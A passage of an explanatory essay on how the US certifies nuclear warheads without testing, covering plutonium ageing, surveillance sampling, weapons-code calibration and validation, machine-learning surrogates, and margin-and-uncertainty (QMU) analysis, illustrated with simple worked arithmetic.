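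Scientists looked for it in plutonium from old warheads, but those samples could only show what had happened up to then. To look further ahead, they made samples that contained some plutonium-238, a form that decays much faster. Suppose that the fast-decaying form breaks down 200 times as quickly as the ordinary metal and makes up 5% of a sample. The whole sample then decays about 11 times as fast as usual:

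0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.95

After five years in the laboratory it has suffered as many decays as ordinary plutonium would in about 55 years.

Accelerated aging imitates natural aging imperfectly. Some displaced atoms drift back into place, a process called annealing, and a sample that ages 11 times as fast has only one-eleventh of the time to anneal the same amount of damage. This is a good reason to compare artificially aged samples with naturally old ones wherever their ages overlap.

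By 2016 nobody had seen void swelling in either kind of sample. The number of bubbles increased with age, but they appeared to stop growing once the helium pressure matched the strength of the surrounding metal. Other properties changed smoothly. In October 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years. That year JASON put the minimum lifetime above 100 years for most types of primary (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*).

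JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing has used up an unacceptable share of the weapon's margin, so these numbers depend on that margin as well as on how the plutonium ages. If ageing reduces performance by 0.1 units a year, a weapon that can tolerate a loss of 10 units lasts 100 years, while one that can tolerate a loss of only 5 lasts 50. Experimenters can measure the changes in the metal, but they need a simulation to calculate the resulting loss of performance.

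Reis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when driven by high explosive, as it would be in a pit. A metal could keep its density and strength in laboratory tests and still respond differently in an implosion.

Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile showed no loss of the properties that matter for performance. After 2010, according to JASON, some effects of age began to appear in both naturally and artificially aged metal. In a short letter, JASON (2019) urged the government to restart pit production quickly while it studied the problem. In 2021, NNSA began a ten-year research plan that includes direct comparisons of new and old plutonium.

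Halfway through that plan, JASON concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on present performance. It expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. It also warns that relying on statistical analyses of historical data collected for other purposes is "difficult, and risky".

NNSA published a summary of the JASON report in August 2026 but withheld the rest, and both sides of the dispute over new pits can find support in it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* argues that ageing gives no urgent reason to make new pits. But JASON recommends building up the ability to make them in case problems appear later.

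Plutonium ageing was an unusually good subject for experiments. Scientists had the actual material, could speed up the ageing, and could look for the failure they feared without exploding anything. Measurements ruled out early void swelling, and simulation became essential only when the laboratories had to estimate a lifetime from small changes in the metal. The missing physics behind the W80's cold failure would have been much harder to find through such experiments, because nobody knew what to look for.

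### Taking warheads apart

Surveillance can find changes that nobody predicted. In the late 1990s the laboratories inspected 11 warheads of each type every year, according to the Arms Control Association article. Technicians X-ray the whole weapon, take it apart and check that each part works. Sometimes they remove the high explosive and test it along with the detonators. They can also cut open a few pits and examine the metal under a microscope. The tests destroy some parts, which then need replacing.

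Other parts have a known life. Technicians routinely replace batteries and containers of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used in boosting. Half of the tritium decays every 12.3 years. Garwin argues that without nuclear tests, the country will have to treat every part of a warhead as having a limited life.

Eleven is a small sample. Suppose that a defect has developed in 10% of the warheads of one type. If inspectors pick 11 at random and always recognise the defect, their chance of finding at least one example is

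1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

or 69%. Over two years it rises to 90%. But if only 1% of the warheads have the defect, the chance in any one year is about 10%, and inspectors would have to open about 230 warheads to reach 90%. At 11 a year, that would take 21 years.

Inspections can reasonably miss a defect in 1% of the warheads, since it does little harm to the arsenal as a whole. Surveillance works best on faults that spread through a warhead type as it ages, such as the decomposing explosive that inspectors found in the W68. It can't detect an error that was in the design from the start. Inspectors who took apart a W80 with its original primary would have found that it matched the drawings, even though the design was flawed.

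Inspections also need steady funding. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) warned that, without budget growth, they would have to compete for money with the refurbishment of old warheads.

An inspector who finds corrosion or a warped part usually cannot tell how it would affect the explosion. The laboratories can try to calculate the effect, which is much of the reason they need computers and mock implosions, or they can replace the part with a new one made like the old one.

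### Copying the old parts

Garwin (1995) favored replacing the part and wrote in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* that "The primary remedy is remanufacture". He wrote this in September 1995, shortly after Clinton chose a zero-yield ban. He thought factories should keep to the same materials and original tolerances, and adopt new methods only to meet those tolerances more reliably. In the later Arms Control Association article, he objects even to casting plutonium parts that factories had usually made from rolled metal.

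There is a strong case for copying a tested design accurately, because the results of its nuclear tests also apply to an accurate copy. They apply to an altered version only if someone can show that the alteration makes no difference, and since 1992 showing this has had to rest partly on calculation. The engineers who changed the explosive in the W52 had also calculated that the change would make no difference.

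Others shared Garwin's view. He co-wrote a 1995 JASON study with three veteran weapon designers and a retired vice president of Sandia, among others. The study recommended closer inspection and the replacement of aged parts. It also identified ways to increase the margins of existing weapons without a nuclear test, such as replacing the boost gas more often. Garwin accepts that copying and simulation together would provide more assurance than copying alone, but he objects to using simulation to justify unnecessary changes.

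Weapon designers have replied that an exact copy is often impossible because materials and manufacturing details change. Miller and colleagues made this argument in 1987, citing the W68 and W84 warheads.

Jacques Bouchard, who directed military work at the French atomic energy commission, raised a similar difficulty in August 1995. He wrote that France would have to rebuild its warheads after about 20 years, and that this required designs less sensitive to small differences in production. He said the main purpose of France's final series of nuclear tests was to prove such designs. Garwin was willing to accept that series if it let France stop testing for good. Bouchard's argument shows why exact copying is difficult, but it gives little support to the idea that simulation can replace it, since he wanted nuclear tests of the altered weapons.

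The United States has not had the factories to follow Garwin's advice on a large scale for pits. After Rocky Flats closed in 1989, Los Alamos made 31 pits for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011. Congress has since called for a capacity of 80 a year, but NNSA does not expect to finish the larger of its two planned plants until between late 2031 and mid-2035, as Liang reports. The long pit lifetimes estimated in 2006 therefore mattered a great deal, because the United States had no quick way to replace short-lived pits.

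Sometimes the laboratories depart from the old manufacturing methods by choice. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile Stewardship Program* says that the refurbishment of the W80 for a new cruise missile uses some new methods to lower costs, speed up production and reduce the need for environmentally sensitive materials. These may be good reasons to change, but they do not show that the old methods had become impossible.

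GAO found that altered designs and ageing parts had both increased the uncertainty in NNSA's computer models, because the old test data no longer fully matched the weapons. In response, NNSA set up the program that includes Scorpius and Zeus. It is spending part of that $2.5 billion to deal with uncertainty caused by altering the warheads, the risk Garwin had warned about.

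## The simulations and what they are checked against

A weapons code is a computer program that calculates how a nuclear explosion develops. According to the *Advanced Simulation & Computing FY15 Implementation Plan*, the laboratories use these codes to assess the stockpile each year, plan refurbishments, study ageing and accidents, and evaluate the faults that inspectors find. The codes also calculate the stages of an explosion that permitted experiments on weapons do not reach.

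The weapons codes are secret, but Livermore has published a good deal about Lasnex and HYDRA, two codes that simulate laser fusion experiments and contain much of the same kind of physics. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), the physicist George Zimmerman created Lasnex in 1970. Its treatment of laser light grew out of a simpler program by Ray Kidder, who later disputed his laboratory's case for testing. Lasnex was the first two-dimensional code to combine all the physics that mattered for laser fusion experiments, including fluid motion, heat flow through electrons, and fusion.

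### How a code steps through an explosion

A code of this kind divides an object into small cells and records the density, temperature, velocity and composition of the material in each. It then calculates how these change over a tiny step of time. Differences in pressure push material from one cell into the next. The new density and temperature determine how fast nuclear reactions run, the reactions release heat, and radiation carries some of that heat into neighbouring cells. All this changes the pressure, and the code starts on the next step. The equations are coupled, meaning that none can be solved without the others.

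The simplest codes model a single line through the device. A two-dimensional code models a slice, which is enough if the device is symmetrical around an axis. A weld or a corroded patch breaks the symmetry, so only a three-dimensional code can represent it properly.

A single equation can show where errors come from. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size. A code that covers one unit of time in a single step adds 1 and gets 2. With ten steps it multiplies by 1.1 ten times and gets 2.59, and with 100 steps it gets 2.70. The exact answer, from calculus, is 2.718. Smaller steps bring the result closer to this number but take more computing.

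The computers of the testing era could handle only coarse steps and large cells, and designers had to simplify some processes and omit others. They compensated with adjustable parameters, which are numbers in the code that a designer can change until the output matches a test. In the example, suppose the true growth rate is 1.2 times the assumed one, but nobody knows this. The test gives 3.32, while the ten-step code gives 2.59. A designer who raises the rate in the code to 1.275 will also get 3.32.

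The code now matches the test, but 1.275 differs from the true rate because it compensates for both a wrong assumption and coarse steps. If the same code is run with 100 steps on a faster computer, the answer rises to 3.55 and the match gets worse, even though the arithmetic is more accurate.

In the testing era, designers had to adjust their weapons codes extensively to fit individual tests, and Miller writes that they often needed different adjustments for different tests "within the same design family". A true physical constant would be the same in every test, so the parameters that changed must have been compensating for something the codes left out or got wrong.

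### Calibration, verification and validation

Calibration means adjusting a code's free parameters until it reproduces known results, as the designer did by choosing 1.275. It can make a code useful for devices very similar to the one tested. But the match with the test isn't evidence that the code is right, because the designer chose the number to produce that match.

Verification checks whether a code solves its equations correctly, and it needs no experiment. In the example, a programmer could set the rate back to 1, compare the ten-step result of 2.59 with the exact answer of 2.718, and see that the steps are too large. This check would not show that the true rate is 1.2, because a code can solve an equation accurately even when the equation has the wrong rate.

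Physicists can solve the equations of a nuclear explosion exactly only in simplified cases, so they also compare codes with each other. Livermore researchers once found that the code HYDRA predicted anomalously higher yields for a fusion target than another code, Lasnex. They reviewed the inputs to both simulations and removed complications that might account for the difference. Different results for the same problem show that at least one code is wrong, but codes that give the same result may still share a wrong assumption, especially if people from the same laboratory wrote them.

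Validation compares a code's predictions with measurements not used to tune it. It can work very well for the non-nuclear parts of a weapon. For a ground-penetrating version of the B61 bomb, engineers simulated the structure 23,000 times under different conditions and compared the resulting statistics with a small number of real drops. They could have run another drop test if the comparison had left doubts.

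At an anniversary conference in October 2015, Ernest Moniz, then the energy secretary, described the equivalent plan for the nuclear explosion. The laboratories would break the explosion into its component processes and validate a model of each by experiment. They would then combine the models into a simulation of the whole explosion and compare it with the old tests, as Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015) reports.

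The first part of this plan is validation in the strict sense, at least when scientists make their prediction before the experiment. The comparison with old tests is harder to classify, because everyone knew the results before the new codes existed. A team that revises its code until it matches an old test has used that test for calibration. The team could hold some tests back until the end, but experienced designers already know roughly how those tests came out. To judge a claim that a code matches a hundred old tests, an outsider would need to know how many of them had influenced the code.

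Much of the old test record's present value comes from devices that failed unexpectedly. Many wrong codes would correctly predict that a device with generous margins succeeds. An unexpected failure is harder to reproduce, because the code must also get the cause right.

Those tests also connect parts of the explosion that current experiments study separately. In slides from Los Alamos, Webster (2012) listed the sources of data for each phase of a weapon's operation. Underground tests are the only source listed for both the phase before the chain reaction and the nuclear phase. The other sources are subcritical experiments, DARHT and JASPER for the earlier phase, and NIF and the Z machine for the nuclear phase.

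### Two codes that fit the same tests

The central difficulty with fitting old data appears in a very small example. An old test series measured the output y of a device at three settings of some quantity x, and the results were 1, 4 and 9. Two teams have written codes for it:

Code A: y = x²

Code B: y = x² + 0.5(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term in Code B is zero whenever x is 1, 2 or 3, because one of the brackets is then zero. Both codes therefore match all three tests exactly.

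| x | Code A | Code B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 4 or 9 | 1, 4 or 9 | None |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.06 | 3% |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| 5 | 25 | 37 | 48% |
| 6 | 36 | 66 | 83% |

The difference between the two teams' codes hardly matters within the tested range, but it matters a great deal at x = 6. The three old results cannot show which team is right, because replacing 0.5 with any other number gives another code that fits them perfectly. A faster computer would not help, because both teams have already done their arithmetic correctly.

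Even within the tested range, the two codes agree closely only if we assume that nothing abrupt happens between the tests. If the number in Code B were 50, the codes would disagree greatly at 2.5. Designers usually have good physical reasons to rule out such jumps, but the W80's failure in the cold shows that they can still be wrong.

A fourth test at x = 4 would quickly distinguish between the two codes. Without one, the teams could try to measure the effect behind the extra term in a laboratory experiment, or find a theoretical reason why it must be zero. This is the main scientific idea of stewardship. The National Academies wrote that the policy implies moving towards "first-principles predictive capability", in which a code works from basic physical laws instead of numbers fitted to tests. The idea is sound, but it applies only to effects that somebody has thought of measuring.

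Researchers at the University of Michigan made such a prediction in a case they could check. They studied radiative shocks, which are shock waves so hot that their own radiation changes how they move. Their data came mainly from shocks in straight cylindrical tubes. They adapted a space-weather code by adding the missing physics, then used it to predict a shock in an elliptical tube.

According to the University of Michigan's *CRASH Final Report* (2022), the team wanted the spread of predicted values to overlap significantly with the spread of measured values, and the two did overlap significantly. This is good evidence that a code built from physical models can make accurate predictions somewhat beyond its data. But an elliptical tube is not very different from a round one, and significant overlap is a fairly loose standard. The team also needed the new experiment to learn that the predictions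 had met it.

### What ten million times more computing buys

In 1993 the planners of stewardship estimated that they had ten years to build computers 10,000 times faster than the fastest at the time, and a million times faster than those designers routinely used. The warheads were ageing, and the last experts with nuclear test experience would soon retire. Reis and colleagues write that the target required speeds to grow about twice as fast as under Moore's law, the expectation that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Moore's law would have given only about a hundredfold increase over ten years.

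The Energy Department set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to reach 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion operations a second. Its machines divided each calculation among thousands of processors, where earlier supercomputers had used a handful. The laboratories had to rework their existing codes to run on them. Charles McMillan, the director of Los Alamos, recalled in 2015 that the laboratories "did not know how to do what we needed to do" on the new machines, and that they had to model all the physics in three dimensions.

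In 1999 Livermore ran the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary. It occupied an entire supercomputer for 20 days and reportedly revealed why a nuclear test had failed more than 20 years earlier. The following year Los Alamos simulated a secondary in three dimensions and compared the result with a nuclear test. The run took 820 hours on the Los Alamos machine and another 196 at Sandia.

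Later machines were much faster than these. Sequoia had 1.6 million processor cores and ran at 17 petaflops, or 17,000 trillion operations a second. It moved to classified work in April 2013, Livermore's director Penrose Albright (2013) told the Senate. NNSA then aimed for a machine about 60 times faster by 2023. The result was El Capitan, also at Livermore, which became the world's fastest computer in November 2024 with a measured speed of 1.742 exaflops, roughly 100 times Sequoia's. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons program, described it to AFCEA, a military communications association, as one of his tools.

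Miller puts the total increase in supercomputing power over 30 years at a factor of ten million. This sounds like more than anyone could need, but three-dimensional simulation uses it up quickly. Start with a flat slice divided into 1,000 by 1,000 cells. A solid block with cells of the same size has 1,000 times as many. Making those cells ten times smaller in every direction multiplies their number by another 1,000. The time steps usually have to become ten times shorter as well, because otherwise a wave could jump across several cells in one step. The extra work is

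1,000 × 1,000 × 10 = 10,000,000

Simulating a solid object instead of a slice, at ten times the detail, would therefore use the entire increase and leave none for better physics. Turbulent fluids contain swirls much smaller than even these cells, so codes have to represent them with approximate formulas, using numbers from theory, experiments or old tests.

Even so, Miller writes that current simulations include physics that designers always knew was important but could not fit into their computers. They can also include the ordinary engineering of building a nuclear device and attaching it to a missile or bomb. Faster machines let designers run the same problem thousands of times with slightly different inputs to find which uncertainties matter most. Finer cells and steps also remove errors that earlier designers had hidden in adjustable parameters, so the remaining parameters are easier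 to interpret.

More computing cannot correct a wrong physical assumption, such as the one the designers of the Bravo test made. In the growth example, a code with the rate set to 1 gets closer to 2.718 as it takes more steps, but the true answer is 3.32.

### The missing energy

Stewardship's best-known success in simulation concerns a puzzle from the 1960s, when Livermore had just developed its first two-dimensional codes for calculating the movement of matter and radiation together. When designers applied these codes to nuclear tests over the following decades, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. Something had to be wrong with the codes or with the interpretation of the measurements, but for about 40 years nobody could find the error.

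The details of this "energy balance" problem are secret, but a made-up case shows how designers could work around it. A code calculates that one stage of a weapon releases 100 units of energy, while the measurements account for only 85. A designer can multiply the energy by 0.85 at that point in the code and get the right yield. The right factor for the next test may be 0.92. The designer can do this for years without learning where the energy went.

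Designers could tolerate this while tests continued, because the next test would expose a bad factor and give them a new one. After 1992 it became a serious problem. A factor of 0.85 that came from a new warhead in 1980 might not suit the same warhead with aged or altered parts.

In 2009 the Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane received the Ernest Orlando Lawrence Award for work on "a longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly", according to the DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*. The official accounts of the award do not identify the anomaly, but it was almost certainly the energy balance problem. Hurricane worked on the design of secondaries. Miller, who nominated him, had worked on the anomaly nearly 30 years earlier and wrote that the search for a physical explanation had failed for years because the physics was so complex.

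Hurricane's team worked on the problem for about a decade and had to combine two very different areas of physics. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award*, he says the team first identified the physical processes responsible, then built computational tools to make predictions about them, and finally ran experiments to check the theory. Bruce Goodwin, then head of the weapons program, said the result was a "physics-based predictive model" that applied to a wide range of conditions in the stockpile.

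The order of events matters for deciding whether the laboratory predicted something or only explained old data better. Hurricane's experiments tested an existing theory and could have refuted it, so to that extent the team made predictions and checked them. But the experiments did not include a nuclear explosion, and all the complete explosions that the new model describes took place before the team began its work.

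Explaining old data can still be strong evidence for a theory. Hurricane compared the work to understanding gravity, and gravity provides an example. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. In 1915, Einstein's theory accounted for the difference without any number that he could adjust to fit it, and physicists were right to be impressed.

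The strength of such evidence depends on how freely designers can adjust the model to fit the tests. Matching ten tests with ten separately adjusted factors is worthless as evidence, because ten free numbers can match almost any ten results. The same agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a single model whose constants were measured in the laboratory, because each match could have failed. Miller writes that the laboratories have replaced adjustable parameters with physical models based on data, which strengthens the evidence. The public cannot tell by how much, because the number of remaining parameters and the quality of the fits are classified.

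So the laboratories appear to have predicted parts of the process and explained the whole much better than before. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was similarly cautious, describing its three-dimensional model of energy balance as a step "on the path toward a predictive stockpile assessment capability". The explanation came roughly 40 years after the problem appeared, with the help of many nuclear tests that had revealed the problem.

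Laser fusion shows how different explaining a result can be from predicting it. The leading codes had wrongly suggested that NIF would soon ignite its fuel. Osolin (2015) reported in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* that Livermore researchers later added effects discovered since the disappointing shots, and that the revised simulations came much closer to the results.

### The tests that the codes still cannot match together

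At the 2015 conference Frank Klotz, the head of NNSA, said "we can simulate every aspect of a nuclear weapon". A simulation can cover every aspect and still get some of them wrong. Ten years later Miller, generally a strong defender of the program, acknowledged that it is still "beyond the state of the art" to describe all the American nuclear tests with a single approach to simulation.

He describes steady progress towards that goal. Designers once matched one test at a time. The program can now match the test history of a single warhead design, and is moving on to broad categories, such as all the devices that use insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off by accident. Within such a category the simulations often need no significant change in calibration from one test to the next, a much more demanding standard than the old codes met.

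The lack of a universal code may not matter much for an existing warhead, because the warhead belongs to a known category and designers can use the approach that works for similar ones. It is a problem for a device that combines features from two categories or fits none. If each category needs its own approach, at least one of those approaches is probably missing some physics that matters in other categories. Nobody can be sure in advance which approach, if any, would suit the new device.

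Mark Schneider, who argued for renewed testing in September 2025, goes further, saying that the laboratories have not shown that they can predict how their weapons would perform in their current state, and cannot do so without nuclear tests. Miller replies that the program makes such predictions regularly. In some cases, such as the ageing of high explosive, scientists can measure the effect directly. In others they can use a small-scale experiment, because the same equations apply at different sizes. They can also compare the internal structure of aged and new materials.

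Miller's reply is convincing for many of the changes that ageing causes. It does not quite answer Schneider, because the laboratories have not checked any prediction of a complete explosion since 1992. But a few new tests would settle less than Schneider suggests, since each would cover one device under one set of conditions. Miller thinks successful demonstration tests could even do harm by making designers overconfident. He considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, and asks whether the people who judge the stockpile understand "what they know and what they don't know". That question is harder to answer when a code matches most of the old tests, because its users see fewer signs that something may be missing.

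### Machine learning at the weapons laboratories

The laboratories have also begun to combine their codes with machine learning. A common method is to build a surrogate model, a program that learns to imitate a slower one. Scientists run the full simulation many times with different inputs and train a neural network on the results. If one run takes ten hours, 1,000 runs take 10,000 hours of machine time, but the trained network can then estimate the result of a new case almost immediately. Designers can use it to search far more possibilities than they could simulate, and then run the full code on the promising ones.

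A surrogate that learns only from a code saves time, but it also learns the code's mistakes, so it adds no evidence about whether the code is right. A network trained on Code A's output will at best give an answer close to 36 at x = 6, even if the true answer is 66. Outside the range of its training examples, it may not even imitate Code A correctly.

Livermore's "cognitive simulation" is meant to overcome this by including experimental results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) describes it as a combination of artificial intelligence, high-performance computing and experiments, and says it has greatly benefited NIF experiments and vaccine development. A network can learn from experiments how real results tend to differ from simulated ones and correct its estimates. This is a flexible form of calibration, so the distinction between calibration and validation still applies. Because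 a network has more adjustable numbers than any older code, it can fit old results very closely for the wrong reasons.

Researchers at NIF can test a correction by firing another shot, and vaccine researchers can make the molecule and test it. Success in either field would not show that the method works for a complete nuclear weapon. The weapons laboratories can train a network on the old nuclear tests but cannot check it against a new one. They can check it against new subcritical experiments, but those are rare.

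In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would install one of OpenAI's reasoning language models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer intended for classified work, and that scientists from all three weapons laboratories would share it. The announcement described planned access to the model and included no evidence of better weapon simulations.

Such a model could plausibly speed up the rewriting of old codes for new machines, which was a major obstacle in the 1990s. It could also find programming errors that human reviewers had missed, or search decades of test reports for an anomaly that nobody had followed up. It might also suggest a physical effect that the codes leave out. The scientists would then have a candidate explanation that still needed a calculation and an experiment, much as Hurricane's team did after its first step. A measured result would be something like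 a revised code that predicted the next subcritical experiment more accurately than the old one, with both predictions written down before the shot.

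## Certifying a warhead by margins, uncertainties and judgement

Every year the directors of the weapons laboratories must decide whether each type of warhead would still work, even though no single code matches all the old tests. In 2001 the laboratories began developing a common method for this decision, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Designers list the points at which a weapon could fail, estimate the margin by which it avoids failure at each one, and compare that margin with the possible error in their estimates. According to GAO, NNSA later endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying warheads.

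The method was partly an answer to complaints about management. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a JASON review for NNSA (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), reports that many people had seen the laboratories' research in the 1990s as "a giant sandbox" with little connection to the problems of particular warheads. In 2003 the heads of the weapons programs at Livermore and Los Alamos proposed in a draft paper that designers draw up a timeline of the critical events in an explosion, then a watch list of the ways each event could go wrong. The laboratories could then spend their money where a weapon came closest to failing.

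### Gates and cliffs

Eardley and colleagues explain the central idea with a petrol engine. A spark needs a minimum amount of energy to ignite the fuel in a cylinder, and making it stronger than that makes almost no difference. A graph of the energy released against the energy of the spark is therefore nearly flat on either side of the minimum, with a steep rise between. Ignition is a "gate" because the rest of the process depends only on whether the fuel ignites.

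The best-known gate in a two-stage weapon is the minimum output that the primary must deliver to set off the secondary. Ordinary error analysis works well far from such a threshold. If a 1% error in some input changes the result by 2%, a 3% error will change it by about 6%. Near the threshold, a 1% error may have no effect while a 3% error stops the process.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that designers expect a primary to deliver 100 and believe that the secondary needs at least 70. They think the output could be 10 lower than calculated, and the true threshold could be 5 higher. The margin M is

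100 − 70 = 30

The cautious way to find the total uncertainty U is to add the two figures:

U = 10 + 5 = 15, so M/U = 30 / 15 = 2.0

This allows for both estimates being wrong in the bad direction at once. The output could then be as low as 90 and the threshold as high as 75, which still leaves a gap of 15. M/U is greater than 1 whenever such a gap remains.

Designers can also combine the figures as a root-sum-square, which gives a smaller total because independent errors seldom reach their worst values together:

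U = √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2, so M/U ≈ 2.7

The assumption that the two estimates are independent is doubtful if the same code produced both. One mistake in the code could make the estimated output too high and the estimated threshold too low.

Suppose the designers have overlooked a process that could reduce the output by another 20. Had they included it, M/U would have been 30/35, or 0.86, by addition and about 1.3 by root-sum-square. By the more cautious method, addition, the same warhead's output could be as low as 70, when the secondary needs 75. The root-sum-square figure is still above 1, so the choice of formula could decide whether the warhead appears to pass.

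This is a good reason to require a ratio well above 1, but how far above depends on what U stands for. The table shows the root-sum-square case, where M/U is 2.7, under three different meanings of U. A standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average.

| What U = 11.2 represents | Chance that the output misses the threshold |
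|---|---|
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | About 0.4% |
| Two standard deviations of a normal distribution | Less than 0.00001% |
| The half-width of a distribution with long tails (a Lorentzian) | About 11% |

In the late 2000s the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two, according to the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*. They also did not know the shape of the distribution. Eardley and colleagues point out that there is too little data on the nuclear parts of weapons to measure it, so designers estimate it from simulations and judgment. The margin also has two definitions. The JASON review defines it as what remains after subtracting U, which would change the 2.0 above to 1.0.

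Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, try to give the ratio a meaning that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. For each uncertain input, they take the largest change in the result that it could cause, and combine these changes as a root-sum-square. If this total is U and the average result is a distance M above the threshold, a theorem guarantees that

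chance of failure ≤ e^(−2(M/U)²)

A margin-to-uncertainty ratio (M/U) of 1 guarantees only that the chance of failure is below 14%, while a ratio of 2 guarantees that it is below 0.04%. Both guarantees require the inputs to vary independently, and U to cover the largest possible disagreements between the code and the real device. Scovel and Steinwart show how to estimate the missing quantities from samples of the real system. But weapon designers cannot collect new samples of a complete explosion, so they cannot use the mathematics to work out how wrong their code might be.

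### What two reviews found

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the failure modes they heard about, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) was between 2 and 10. The high end of that range leaves much more room for error. If the margin is 30 and the ratio is 2, the known uncertainty is 15, and an overlooked effect of 15 would use up the rest of the margin. At a ratio of 10, the known uncertainty is only 3, and the overlooked effect would have to be 27. For at least one component the ratio was unsatisfactory, and the laboratories introduced a design change to raise it.

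The review accepts that designers might miss a failure mode. But it warns against letting such "unknown unknowns" halt the program, since anyone can use them to argue against everything short of new nuclear tests. It adds that by then experts understood almost everything in weapon design at least qualitatively. This may be right about the designs in the stockpile, whose problems designers had studied for decades, but it still relies on experts to judge the limits of their own knowledge.

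Eardley and colleagues tried to measure that difficulty. NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, and then lost two shuttles. To find a comparable record for weapon designers, the reviewers asked people from the laboratories how many nuclear tests had confounded the experts who planned them. The informal answer was about 24 out of nearly 1,200, or 2%. The reviewers suggested that an independent historian do a proper count.

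Today's designers would probably do worse than the 2%, because the experts who achieved it had a new test to correct them every few weeks or more often. The 2% is also a share of tests, while a country with a few warhead types has to worry about individual designs. In the 1987 count, the share of designs that needed further tests was much higher than 2%.

Congress then asked for another opinion, and the National Research Council produced *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The committee found QMU a "sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to use it more, but it was much less satisfied with how they worked out U.

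The laboratories mostly estimated uncertainty by varying the inputs to a code and recording how much the output changed. This assumes that a flawed code can still calculate its own sensitivity accurately. In the earlier example of two codes that fit the same tests, Code A gives y = x². If x is 4 ± 0.1, Code A gives 16 ± 0.8, while Code B gives 19. A team that varied only the inputs to Code A would report an uncertainty of 0.8 and could be wrong by 3.

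Some simulations had also not converged, which means that smaller cells or time steps would still have changed the answer. In practice, the laboratories did not estimate this error, so it got mixed up with errors in the physics, and the committee warned that scientists could blame the wrong one. Four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", still stood in for physics that nobody understood in detail.

The laboratories had not solved the problem of combining uncertainties either. They usually simulated the primary and the secondary separately, so variations in the first calculation did not carry over into the second unless a designer put them in by hand. The committee's ideal was to simulate the whole explosion many times with different inputs and look at the spread of final yields. That avoids choosing between addition and root-sum-square, but it needs far more computing. The spread would still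 not include the effects of any physics missing from the code.

The committee also wanted the laboratories to separate two kinds of uncertainty that can produce the same percentage. In its first example, loose manufacturing makes 10% of the devices fail. In its second, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, and there is a 10% chance that none of them will work. A planner who assigns two weapons to a target has a 99% chance of at least one success in the first case. In the second case, the chance stays at 90% however many weapons the planner assigns, because they would all fail together, and a single reliability figure doesn't show that risk.

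Some of these criticisms are probably out of date, because faster computers should help with convergence and, according to Miller, the laboratories have replaced many of the old adjustments. But neither improvement establishes how far a simulation's agreement with one experiment applies to a different device, which the committee thought only expert judgment could settle.

### Margin in place of knowledge

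Designers can also deal with a missing effect by increasing the margin until the effect no longer matters. In the example, if they alter the primary to deliver 130 instead of 100, the margin rises from 30 to 60. With the overlooked 20 included in the uncertainty, M/U is now 1.7 by addition and 2.6 by root-sum-square. The weapon works even though the designers still do not know about the missing process.

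Katz (2018), in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space*, shows why this works with a simple model of igniting gas. As the gas reacts, heat leaks away and the reacting region spreads out. Nearly all of the gas burns if it starts hot enough, but if it starts too cool, it disperses before much of it can burn. Katz varied the other quantities in the model, such as the reaction rate and the speed of spreading. Each had its greatest effect at the same starting temperature, the one at the cliff, and little effect far from it. A designer who keeps well away from the cliff is therefore also protected against errors in quantities he has never measured, provided the errors are not too large.

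Katz adds that some systems are so sensitive that two apparently identical copies behave differently, which complicates tests as well as simulations. Near a cliff, the range of possible results is likely to be broad, and finding where 95% of them lie might take 50 to 100 tests. Eardley and colleagues say nobody knows how far this applies to nuclear weapons. If it does, one successful test of a weapon with a small margin would prove little, but a large margin would still help.

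The laboratories have used QMU to look for such improvements. Los Alamos examined the W88, a submarine missile warhead whose designers wanted a high yield for its weight and accepted a small margin in the primary. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that this analysis led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase the margin. The analysis also let Los Alamos close an investigation after nine years.

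But a design change that raises margin may bring a new uncertainty, as Eardley and colleagues warn, and without nuclear tests the designers may be unable to say how large it is. This is a version of Garwin's old objection to altering warheads. The safest improvements are probably those that leave the tested parts alone, such as replacing the boost gas more often. Extra margin also helps only at the gate where designers add it. If they have left a failure mode off the watch list, the weapon may have no protection against it.

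### The annual assessment

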